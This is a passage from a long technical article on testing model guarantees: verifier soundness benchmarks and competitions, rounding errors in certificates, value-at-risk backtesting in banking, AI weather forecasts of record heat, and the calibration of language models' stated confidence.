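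The method can also give a badly wrong estimate without any sign of trouble. Suppose strong downward gusts also cause the failure, so the true rate is 63 in a million. The shifted distribution practically never produces a downward gust of that size, so the estimate stays at about 32 in a million, with the same small standard error. The tester therefore has to know roughly where all the failures are before choosing q. Adaptive stress testing can help find them, but the estimate will usually omit any kind of failure that the search misses. The weights also depend on p, so if extreme gusts are more common in reality than under a bell curve, the estimate will be too low.

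### Replaying failures on the real machine

In the F-16 test, the crash from 2,338.4 feet took the aircraft 0.04 feet (about 1.2 centimetres) below ground level. No simplified model of a fighter is that accurate. An engineer needs a limit on the simulator's error to know what a result like this means for a real aircraft.

Conformance testing checks such a limit. The engineer gives the real machine and the model the same input, records what both do, and checks whether the difference ever exceeds a stated error ε. For the car's speed, the claim is

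|v_real(t) − v_model(t)| ≤ ε at every time t.

If this is true, the real robustness score also differs from the simulated one by at most ε, because changing every value of 120 − v(t) by at most ε changes the lowest value by at most ε. With ε = 3, a simulated score of −5 means the real car will break the speed limit too, and a score of 5 means it won't. With a score of −2, the real car may or may not break the limit.

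The same argument works for longer requirements, since taking the lower or higher of two scores never enlarges an error. But a requirement on the gap between two cars needs 2ε, because both positions can be off by up to ε.

A model can be good enough for most purposes and still change gear a tenth of a second before the real gearbox does, so that the two are in different gears for that tenth of a second. Practical definitions of how closely a model matches the real system therefore also allow a small shift in time, and the tester has to allow for the same shift in the requirement's time limits.

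The stated error ε is a hard bound, so a tester can search for inputs that violate it, using ε minus the largest difference as the score. Each step of that search requires a run of the real machine.

The winner's curse also applies to searches in a simulator, since some inputs have low scores only because the model is wrong there. Kötz and colleagues had to keep the time steps in their surrogate model fixed, because an optimiser could otherwise have lengthened them and found "violations" that were only numerical errors.

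Their method replays every counterexample on the original system and adds the replay of any false one to the surrogate's training data. In one case the surrogate predicted a score of −2.13 and the replay gave −2.01. On two requirements for the magnet, the method found genuine violations within four rounds every time, and on a third it succeeded in six of ten runs. Kundu and colleagues also replay every counterexample, but their neural-network method excludes false ones from the next search instead of retraining the network.

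In both studies, the original system was a simulation, so the replays caught the surrogates' errors but could not show whether a real magnet or car would fail. To find out, an engineer has to run the input on the real machine. If the machine fails, the counterexample is genuine; otherwise, the simulator is wrong on that input.

Some failures are too dangerous to replay directly. A test pilot can instead fly the F-16 manoeuvre at high altitude with an imaginary ground level, though the thinner air changes how the aircraft handles. Replaying counterexamples also can reveal only false alarms. If the simulator makes the system look safer than it is, the search finds no counterexample to replay, so the engineer should also test some inputs that narrowly passed in simulation.

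### Learned predictors

To use falsification on a learned predictor, a tester needs a score, a search space and a source of ground truth. The engineering firm's hard bound, that its model is never wrong by more than 10 kilonewtons, provides the score:

ρ = 10 − |predicted load − true load|.

The permitted sizes, alloys and temperatures form the search space. This works well for a hook because a few numbers describe it completely. For a model that reads medical images, almost every combination of pixel values is meaningless noise, so the tester first has to find a way to generate only realistic images. The choice of search space can decide the result, as it probably did for the steam condenser.

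Ground truth is usually the hardest of the three to get. The car's speed limit concerns only what the car does, so one simulation is enough to compute each score. The firm's bound compares a prediction with reality, so each score requires breaking a hook or running a more accurate simulation. If the firm can break 30 hooks, it could still run a search like those that found violations of the speed limit, using a surrogate to predict where the error is largest, but it can't run a search that needs 1,500. Learned world models have the same problem, since someone has to find out what would really have happened after each action.

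If the guarantee is probabilistic, the tester also has to repeatedly sample cases from the region the search found, using statistics that account for the adaptive choice of that region.

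## Testing formal certificates and the tools that issue them

A search that finds no counterexample leaves open whether one exists. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to settle this by proof. Its usual claim concerns small changes to one input x₀: if no number in the input changes by more than ε, the network's answer stays the same. Write h(x) for the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The verifier then has to prove that

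h(x) > 0 for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i.

This is a hard bound on far too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier calculates with ranges. Take an invented network with two inputs between −1 and 1, for which

h = 3.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

1. Each maximum is at most 2, so h is at least 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. This doesn't settle the question.
2. Split the range of x₂ at zero. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, the first maximum is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so h is at least 0.5.
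3. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, the two limits change places, and h is again at least 0.5.
4. Since h is positive in both halves, the property holds.

This method is called branch and bound. For larger networks, verifiers use tighter limits and may need very many pieces. If they run out of time, they give no answer.

A proof does not by itself remove any of the four causes of failure described at the start. A program that omitted one of the two halves would still issue a certificate. The proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A certificate can also be true but address the wrong question.

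### Networks with planted counterexamples

Testing a verifier requires cases with known answers, which are hard to get. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers, a tool called Marabou certified every case in a set of vision transformers (a type of image-recognition network), and no other tool could refute any of them. The certificates later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on.

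Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, get around this by training networks that have counterexamples in known places:

1. Pick ten random inputs and give each a random label. For each one, choose a point near a corner of the permitted range and give it the other label.
2. Train the network to get these planted points wrong, but only just. A large error would be easy for an attack to find.
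3. At the same time, attack the network around every input and train it to answer correctly at the points the attacks reach. Reuse the points from the last 300 rounds, because otherwise the network unlearns old ones.
4. Attack the finished network much harder, from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each and then with a second set of attacks. Discard every case in which an attack succeeds.

Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived, in 26 small networks. They are hard to find partly because a range with 25 inputs has about 34 million corners, and partly because the pockets of wrong answers are tiny. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured this, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, while the permitted change was 0.2 or 0.5.

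Any certificate for one of the 206 cases is false, and showing this doesn't require a second tool. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary cases, whose right answers are unknown, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

| Tool | Networks with false certificates | Planted cases falsely certified in those networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | two with average pooling | 10 of 10 (7 of 10 with another setting) |
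| NeuralSAT | the same two | 10 of 10 (4 of 10 with another setting) |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one with the tanh function, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | none | 0 |
| PyRAT | none | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of numbers with its average. Both tools calculate their limits with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that each patch begins exactly where the last one ends. If the patches overlapped, the library gave wrong limits without any warning. Its developers have since fixed this. Before the fix, a user might have taken the agreement between two leading verifiers as confirmation, although both had the error from the same code. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

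A clean result on the benchmark is much weaker evidence, because a tool can avoid issuing false certificates by issuing no certificates at all. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued no false certificates for the networks with average pooling, but they didn't certify any of the ordinary cases in those networks either.

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four networks. One fault made the tools drop a random share of the new pieces at each step of branch and bound. The benchmark exposed it only when that share reached 38–45%, so a verifier that skipped a third of the pieces would have passed. Another fault shrank the ranges towards the original input, and the benchmark exposed it only once they had shrunk by 26–50%. This is probably because even a faulty tool often couldn't complete a proof within the 100-second time limit.

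### Wrong claims in VNN-COMP

In VNN-COMP, a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). If the counterexample is valid, the other tool's certificate is false.

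The same rules applied in 2026. A tool therefore loses points for a false certificate only if another tool finds a counterexample. With these scores, issuing a doubtful certificate raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance of a refutation is below one in 16.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. One of them, SobolBox, samples and optimises inputs and certifies a property if the outputs it finds stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes these certificates as "high-confidence but unsound". On a set of 21 properties of image generators, SobolBox received credit for nine certificates, one more than any other tool. It also received two penalties there, which took away more points than it had gained.

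The 2026 competition also included the vision transformers from 2023, and again one tool certified every case. This time it was ACT, which certified all 200, while α,β-CROWN certified 123 and the other tools fewer. Nobody refuted any of these certificates, and ACT received full points. This may be a real advance, but a bug in ACT could produce the same scores. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases where attacks could find counterexamples, and they say the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. On another image benchmark, ACT certified only 35 cases and α,β-CROWN certified 127, which is a reason for some suspicion. An easy check would be to run ACT on the two vision transformers in the original SoundnessBench, which have 20 planted counterexamples.

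The 2026 competition, which ACT did not enter, included a newer version of SoundnessBench with 60 properties of two larger networks. This version contains no vision transformers.

| Tool | Certified | Refuted | Penalties | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
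| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

NeuralSAT's eight penalties don't necessarily mean eight false certificates, because Ladner and colleagues count invalid and missing counterexamples in the same column as false certificates. The total can be much larger than the number of false certificates. Agate, a new tool, collected 955 penalties across the regular benchmarks, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. Separate counts would be more useful, because a false certificate may lead people to rely on an unsafe network, while a broken counterexample wastes their time.

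The planted counterexamples are also no longer well hidden. In the 2024 tests, the tools missed most of them, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck have now refuted most of the properties. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed the benchmark. This progress helps users of those tools but weakens the test, because a tool that finds a counterexample early stops before attempting a proof, and errors in its proof code can go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks whenever better attacks appear.

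Another benchmark in the competition, SAT ReLU, includes both properties known to hold and properties known to be violated. Its designer generated 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a network that violates its property exactly when the formula has a solution. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. One of them was Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool. It came second overall and received no penalties in the regular benchmarks. That is a good record, but for most of its 1,947 certificates in those benchmarks, nobody has independently established whether the property holds. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring against known answers where these exist.

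### Rounding errors

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. A linear classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers "safe" if its score, x₁ + x₂ + b, is positive. For a certain input the score is 1. The distance from that input to the nearest one with a different answer is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. But the computer rounds √2 to 1.41, divides 1 by 1.41 and certifies a radius of 0.709. Lowering both numbers by 0.5005 moves the input a distance of 0.7078, which is within the certified radius, but changes the score to −0.001. Rounding has made the certificate false, although the formula and the program are both correct.

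Computers usually keep 7 or 16 digits, so the gap between the true radius and the certified one is normally tiny. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) developed an attack that finds counterexamples in this gap. It finds the direction that leads most directly to a different answer, moves the full certified distance in that direction, and tries thousands of neighbouring numbers that differ only in their last digits.

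The attacker also has to compute the length of the change, which introduces rounding error too. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes in two ways. For the looser count, the length computed by ordinary software must be within the certified radius, while for the stricter count, an upper limit on the true length must be within it.

| Target | Success, looser count | Success, stricter count |
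|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with many inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of handwritten digits, highest of 45 | 23.2% | 0.16% |
| Very small network, certified by β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Ordinary small network, certified by an optimisation solver | 15.8% | not tested |

All of these rates should be zero. The stricter count proves that some certificates for linear classifiers were false. The evidence for neural networks is weaker, since some of those changes may really have been slightly longer than the certified radius.

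The rates for networks also don't estimate how often certificates fail in ordinary use. Jin and colleagues first found a change that altered the network's answer, then asked the verifier to certify exactly that distance. This put the test as close to the boundary as possible, where the result depends on the last digits. A user who asks about a fixed distance will rarely be so close. But an attacker can choose such cases deliberately, and a hard bound should hold for those too.

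Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not reliable, because rounding errors grow with the number of calculations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the error reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. In the three-digit example, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so the radius lies between 0.704 and 0.710. The certificate should give 0.704, which is below the true radius of 0.7071. When certificates were computed this way, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

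Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another tool's counterexample to it was also accepted. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a certificate only if it met every limit exactly when the organisers ran the network in a fixed software environment. If the input was valid but the outputs missed their limits by up to 0.0001, the tool that supplied the counterexample still received its points, but the other tool's certificate stood. The outputs in that environment are still rounded, so other software may give a different answer when they are very close to a limit.

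### A disputed attack on randomised smoothing

Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomised smoothing, where the permitted failure rate was 0.1%. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), Voráček and Hein write that they could not reproduce this result. The two groups disagree about what counts as a counterexample to a majority vote.

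Nobody can compute the vote of all possible noisy copies of an input exactly, so the certificate relies on a sample. If p is a cautious lower limit on the winner's share and σ is the size of the noise, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

At distance R, the certificate guarantees only that the same answer still has at least half the votes. An attack at that distance therefore often produces an almost even vote, and the majority in a sample can easily differ from the true majority. If the right answer has 50.5% of the votes, it will lose in more than a third of samples of 1,000 noisy copies. Because sampling error can look like a successful attack, refuting the certificate requires a confidence interval that puts the right answer's true share below 50%.

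Together, this objection and the failure to reproduce the result are a good reason to disregard the 21% figure. But the usual implementations of randomised smoothing can still issue false certificates. Voráček and Hein give their own example, in which the certified radius is 1.26 but a counterexample lies at a distance of 0.8. They also propose a version that remains sound despite rounding and takes about as long to run.

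### True certificates that mislead

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks show that a provable statement can be far from what users care about. One certifies that an object-recognition network for indoor robots gives the same answer when its camera moves, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another certifies that a controller keeps a small drone stable, but the proof uses a neural network to approximate the drone's motion, and the certificate does not establish how accurate that approximation is.

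A third benchmark concerns sentences, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generated variations of each sentence, converted them to lists of numbers and drew the smallest box containing them. A verifier can prove that the network classifies everything in the box correctly, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

Cryptographic certificates have a similar weakness. Suppose the engineering firm wants to prove to customers that its intervals had 95% coverage on a test set, but keep its model secret. It can publish a digital fingerprint that commits it to one model, run the test and attach a cryptographic proof that this model produced the result. Customers can check the proof without seeing the model, and the firm can't swap in another model or invent the coverage figure.

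Researchers reported in July 2026 that a developer can produce certificates of this general kind honestly and still mislead people if the assumptions about the data are false. The cryptography can establish that the firm did the calculation correctly, but not that the hooks in the test resemble the ones a customer will buy. If the firm tested last year's steel and has since changed supplier, the proof will still pass every check. Customers may trust the figure more than an ordinary test report, because they think the proof covers more than the calculation.

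### Using certificates and tests together

SoundnessBench also illustrates the value of a sound certificate, which rules out failures in a stated range of inputs even when no practical amount of testing would find them. Attacks of up to five million steps failed to find any of the benchmark's 206 planted counterexamples, so a tester who relied on attacks alone would have found nothing wrong. A sound verifier might have run out of time on those cases, but it would never have certified them.

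Certificates usually cover only some cases, even for networks trained to be easy to certify. One network in VNN-COMP classified 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified the answer for 66.0% against changes of up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. For another 6.6% of the photographs, it reached no conclusion within 1,000 seconds. Attacks are still useful for those photographs, since they may find a counterexample.

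Users of a verifier should also test the verifier itself, ideally with planted counterexamples in networks of the same type as their own, since the error in auto_LiRPA affected only one type of layer. A better long-term solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. A bug in the verifier then matters much less, because the checker would reject a faulty proof. Some verifiers can already do this, and the organisers of VNN-COMP hope eventually to require it. The checker would still accept a correct proof based on a model that doesn't match the real drone, so someone also has to test the real drone in flight.

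## Backtesting: comparing past claims with what happened

As people use a model, they accumulate a record of its claims and the actual outcomes. Banks call comparing the two "backtesting" and have done it under official rules since the late 1990s. Unlike most of the tests described so far, a backtest uses real cases at their actual frequency, including some that no tester would have thought of.

### A claimed limit on daily losses

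A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies estimates every day how much it could lose by the next day. Its 1% value at risk (VaR) is the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. If the VaR is $10 million, the bank claims a 99% chance of losing no more than that. This is a probabilistic guarantee, and a day with a larger loss is called an exceedance. VaR doesn't limit how large the loss can be on such a day.

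*A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) explains that since 1998, banks with large trading businesses have had to hold capital in proportion to their own VaR estimates, usually at least three times the recent average. This gives them a reason to report low figures. If profits and losses follow a bell curve, the loss a bank exceeds on 3% of days is about 20% smaller than the loss it exceeds on 1% of days, so a bank that reported the smaller figure would need about 20% less capital.

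Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count a bank's exceedances over the last 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The capital multiplier is 3 in the green zone, rises from 3.4 to 3.85 across the yellow zone, and is 4 in the red zone. Later Basel rules keep the same boundaries, and the largest penalty still raises the multiplier by a third.

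If exceedances are independent and each day has probability p of one, the probability of exactly x in 250 days is

P(x) = C(250, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)^(250 − x),

where C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01, and the probabilities of zero to four exceedances are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so the test penalises a correct model 10.8% of the time. The same sum for other levels of coverage gives this table:

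| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, as claimed | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 97% coverage, which allows three times the permitted exceedances, lands in the green zone about one year in eight. A correct model has a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in ten years. The Basle Committee created the yellow zone because it knew that no single threshold would avoid both passing bad models and flagging sound ones. A bank in the yellow zone should normally expect a penalty, but it can try to show that its model is sound and that the exceedances were bad luck.

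Banks must also define the profit or loss they compare with VaR. VaR describes the positions a bank holds at the end of one day, but the next day's profit also includes fees and the results of new trades. Steady fee income can hide an exceedance, and a loss on a new trade can cause one that VaR was not meant to cover. The committee urges banks to test against both their actual profits and the profits they would have made if their positions had not changed.

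### The rate of exceedances and their timing

Kupiec's test, from 1995, measures how far the observed rate of exceedances is from the claimed one. With x exceedances in T days and an observed rate r = x/T, the statistic is

LR = 2 × ln[(r/p)ˣ × ((1 − r)/(1 − p))^(T − x)].

The test statistic is zero if the observed exceedance rate is exactly 1%, and the usual 5% test rejects the model if the statistic exceeds 3.84. Over 250 days, six exceedances give a statistic of 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so the test rejects a model with seven or more. According to Campbell, a year of data gives only a 65% chance of detecting a model with 97% coverage instead of the claimed 99%, and two years give a chance of about 90%.

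Neither the Basel test nor Kupiec's test depends on when the exceedances happen. Suppose a bank has four exceedances in a year, all on consecutive days. It is in the green zone, and Kupiec's statistic is only 0.8. But if exceedances were independent, the chance that the four would fall on consecutive days is about one in 640,000.

*Evaluating interval forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) addresses this by requiring that an accurate VaR have the right rate of exceedances and that past exceedances not help to predict the next one. To test the second requirement, it compares how often an exceedance follows another exceedance with how often one follows an ordinary day. In the example, an exceedance followed three of the four exceedance days but only one of the 245 other days. The statistic for this difference is about 23, above the same threshold of 3.84. Adding it to Kupiec's statistic tests both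 requirements together, with a threshold of 5.99.

Clustering shows that the limit fails under particular conditions, usually the worst ones. Suppose the bell curve of daily results is three times as wide on the 10% of days when markets are turbulent. If a bank sets a fixed VaR that losses exceed on exactly 1% of all days, they will exceed it on about 10% of the turbulent days and almost never on calm ones. The turbulent days are like the cold hooks, except that they tend to arrive together, and a bank may find it harder to recover from several large losses in a row than from the same losses spread over a year.

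Christoffersen's test often misses this problem too. It compares only neighbouring days, so it would overlook exceedances that came every other day. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated a market with changing volatility 1,000 times. One model assumed constant volatility at the correct long-run average. Kupiec's test rejected it in 21% of runs and the combined test in 25%. For a model based on the previous 500 days of returns, the figures were 23% and 33%.

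Lopez also proposed scoring each exceedance as 1 plus the square of the amount by which the loss exceeded the VaR. In most cases, this score distinguished the true model from the others more often than a simple count did. It also reflects harm better, since a loss of five times the VaR counts for much more than a loss just above the VaR.

### Exceedances in financial crises

According to Contreras's *Is VAR a useful tool in volatile markets?*, many banks reported a sharp rise in exceedances in 2007 and 2008. O'Brien and Szerszen's *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014) found that the VaRs of a number of large banks were highly conservative before the crisis, but that exceedances during it were "excessive and clustered". A later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), found that the banks' VaRs were too conservative again afterwards.

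Supervisors who looked only at the calm years would have seen few exceedances and little reason to worry. The Basle Committee had warned that any VaR model can fail when markets change suddenly, because all of them rely on past behaviour. But the banks could probably have produced better estimates. O'Brien and Szerszen also estimated VaRs from the banks' own trading revenues with GARCH, a standard method that updates its volatility estimate after each day's result. In the crisis, these VaRs had fewer exceedances than the banks' own, and the exceedances did not cluster.

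Regulators adopted interim measures known as Basel II.5 in 2009, according to IFLR's *PRIMER* on market risk. Among other things, these measures added a second VaR that banks calculate from a past period of market stress. This reduces the dependence on recent calm data, though a future crisis may differ from the period used.

After markets plunged in March 2020, some supervisors eased the penalties. The European Central Bank temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that its supervisors set, to offset the increase from new exceedances. One argument for this is that exceedances caused by a single shock are not independent evidence of a bad model. But the change also weakens the penalty for models that adjust too slowly.

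A high count of exceedances can look worse than it is. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that about three dozen US banks had a combined 10 to 30 exceedances per quarter from late 2021 to early 2023, up from at most seven in any quarter of the preceding year and a half. But 36 banks with exactly 99% coverage should have a combined total of about 23 per quarter. The average rate in the volatile period was therefore roughly what the banks had claimed, and the earlier VaRs were too cautious. Individual banks may still have had far too many exceedances, which can't be seen from the total.

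### AI weather forecasts of record heat

Weather forecasts provide a much larger record, because outcomes are known within days at thousands of places. AI models that learn from past weather now often beat physics-based models on average. Record-breaking heat is a harder test, because it is hotter than anything in the local data they learned from.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used 162,751 heat records from 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately. HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models underestimated the temperatures, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record.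 Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. These AI models give a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 40 °C, the average is 38, which is 2 degrees too low whenever the hotter outcome occurs. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the average will underestimate the cases that turn out to be extreme, with larger errors for larger extremes.

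Looking only at records that occurred also leaves out false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both for forecasts of 2022, one to ten days ahead. Per 100 heat records that occurred, their rates work out as follows:

| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
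| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES is the best of the four if a missed record does a user more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora is the best if the ratio is lower. A user could also treat an AI forecast slightly below the record as a warning. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contain roughly similar amounts of information about extremes, except Pangu-Weather, which contains less.

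None of these single forecasts includes an error guarantee. An ensemble does include a claim about its own errors, because the spread of its dozens of forecasts indicates the uncertainty. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 20% chance of a new record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI ensembles for 2022 against the European centre's physics-based ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction.

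| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed per 100 forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 148 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 97 |

In a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 50, the true temperature would be above every member in about 2% of all cases. But the middle column covers only cases that turned out hot, so it doesn't show by itself that any ensemble is badly calibrated. The last column is better evidence because it includes every case. The AI ensembles forecast about the right number of records. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed as few records as they did, but only by forecasting too many.

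This good result depends on which dataset is used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used the European centre's estimates of the weather at the start of each forecast, the same kind of data that the AI models had learned from. Those estimates contain 795,818 heat records for 2022, and another widely used dataset, ERA5, contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The AI models lost much of their advantage when checked against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting records three days ahead.

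The AI models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but 50–52% of the stations' record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses occur because a station measures one spot, whereas a forecast describes a square roughly 25 kilometres wide. But a town that relied on an AI ensemble's range of forecasts would still find that its record heat exceeded that range about half the time.

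Van Velthoven and colleagues examined heat further beyond the old records, counting cases that exceeded them by at least two standard deviations of the local monthly maximum. They used ERA5 as the truth. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred. Two AI ensembles forecast it more than twice as often as it occurred, and two others about two thirds as often. All four AI ensembles had better overall scores than the physics-based one, but there were only 28 such cases, which may have come from just a few heatwaves.

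The better scores also came largely from cases in which no record was broken. For ordinary heat records, these cases accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement. When records did occur, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ones. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but they don't show that a model predicts unprecedented heat well.

### Limits of records of use

A backtest reveals a failure only after the failure has caused harm. Banks learned that their value-at-risk (VaR) estimates were too low from the losses they took in 2007 and 2008. Their earlier records covered mostly calm conditions, and more data from calm conditions would not have revealed the problem.

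Rare events also provide little data. If a bank claimed that its losses would exceed a limit on only 0.1% of trading days, it would expect that to happen about once every four years. Weather researchers have hundreds of thousands of record-breaking cases, but neighbouring places share the same heatwave, so the number of independent events is far smaller.

People who act on a prediction can change the outcome. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will probably die and doctors save the patient with extra treatment, the prediction looks wrong in the record even if it was right. Recalculating a bank's profits as if its positions had not changed removes some of this effect. Heat forecasts avoid the problem because they do not alter the temperature. The problem is worse for the engineering firm, because its customers avoid loads close to the predicted breaking point. Most hooks in service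 therefore never break, and nobody learns whether the intervals predicted for them were right.

Models also change faster than records accumulate. A bank that replaces its VaR model after a bad year needs another year to get 250 days of results for the new one. The European centre has increased the resolution of its physics-based ensemble since 2022, so the figures above describe an older version. Researchers can avoid the wait by running a new model on past data, as they did with the AI weather models. But its developers may already know how older models did in those years, and may have made choices that happen to suit that period. Forecasts stored before the outcome don't have this problem.

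## Language models that state their own confidence

A language model will attach a confidence to almost any answer if the user asks for one. If the engineering firm asks a chatbot for the breaking load of a hook, the chatbot may give 50 kilonewtons with a 95% interval from 46 to 54, just as the firm's own model did. But the chatbot generates the interval as text, like the rest of its answer, and does not calculate it from tests on hooks. The interval could still be accurate, because a model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, but only a test can show whether it is.

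### What each kind of self-report claims

| Form | Example | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "90% sure" | Whether about 90% of such answers are correct |
| Interval | "95% interval: 46 to 54" | Whether about 95% of such intervals contain the true value |
| Hedge | "probably" | Nothing definite, until someone gives the word a number |
| Token probability | 0.9 for the letter B | The same as for a percentage |
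| Abstention | "I don't know" | The error rate among the answers given, and the share of questions answered |

A stated confidence of 100% is a hard bound, so a single wrong answer refutes it.

To check confidence that a model states in words, researchers have to assign each phrase a probability. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) let models choose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and spread these evenly from 0% to 100%. "Very high" confidence therefore counts as complete certainty, which few people would mean by it, so part of the measured overconfidence comes from the scale.

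Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, the probability of that letter can serve as its confidence. This works badly when the model reasons in writing first. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of the letter C is no longer a fair measure of confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes another method, which is to sample several answers and convert their agreement into a probability, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

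To abstain on the right questions, a model has to give lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains that calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A model that states 80% confidence for every question and answers 80% of them correctly is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which questions to leave to an engineer.

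The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. The Brier score combines calibration and ranking:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. On questions with four options, a random guesser who always states 25% scores 0.19. A model that answers 70% correctly but always states 100% scores 0.30, which is worse. This happens in practice. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 leading models and found that several scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, despite reasonable accuracy. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

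### Intervals that miss too often

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested intervals with FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. Each answer is a power of ten, such as 10¹³ for the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania.

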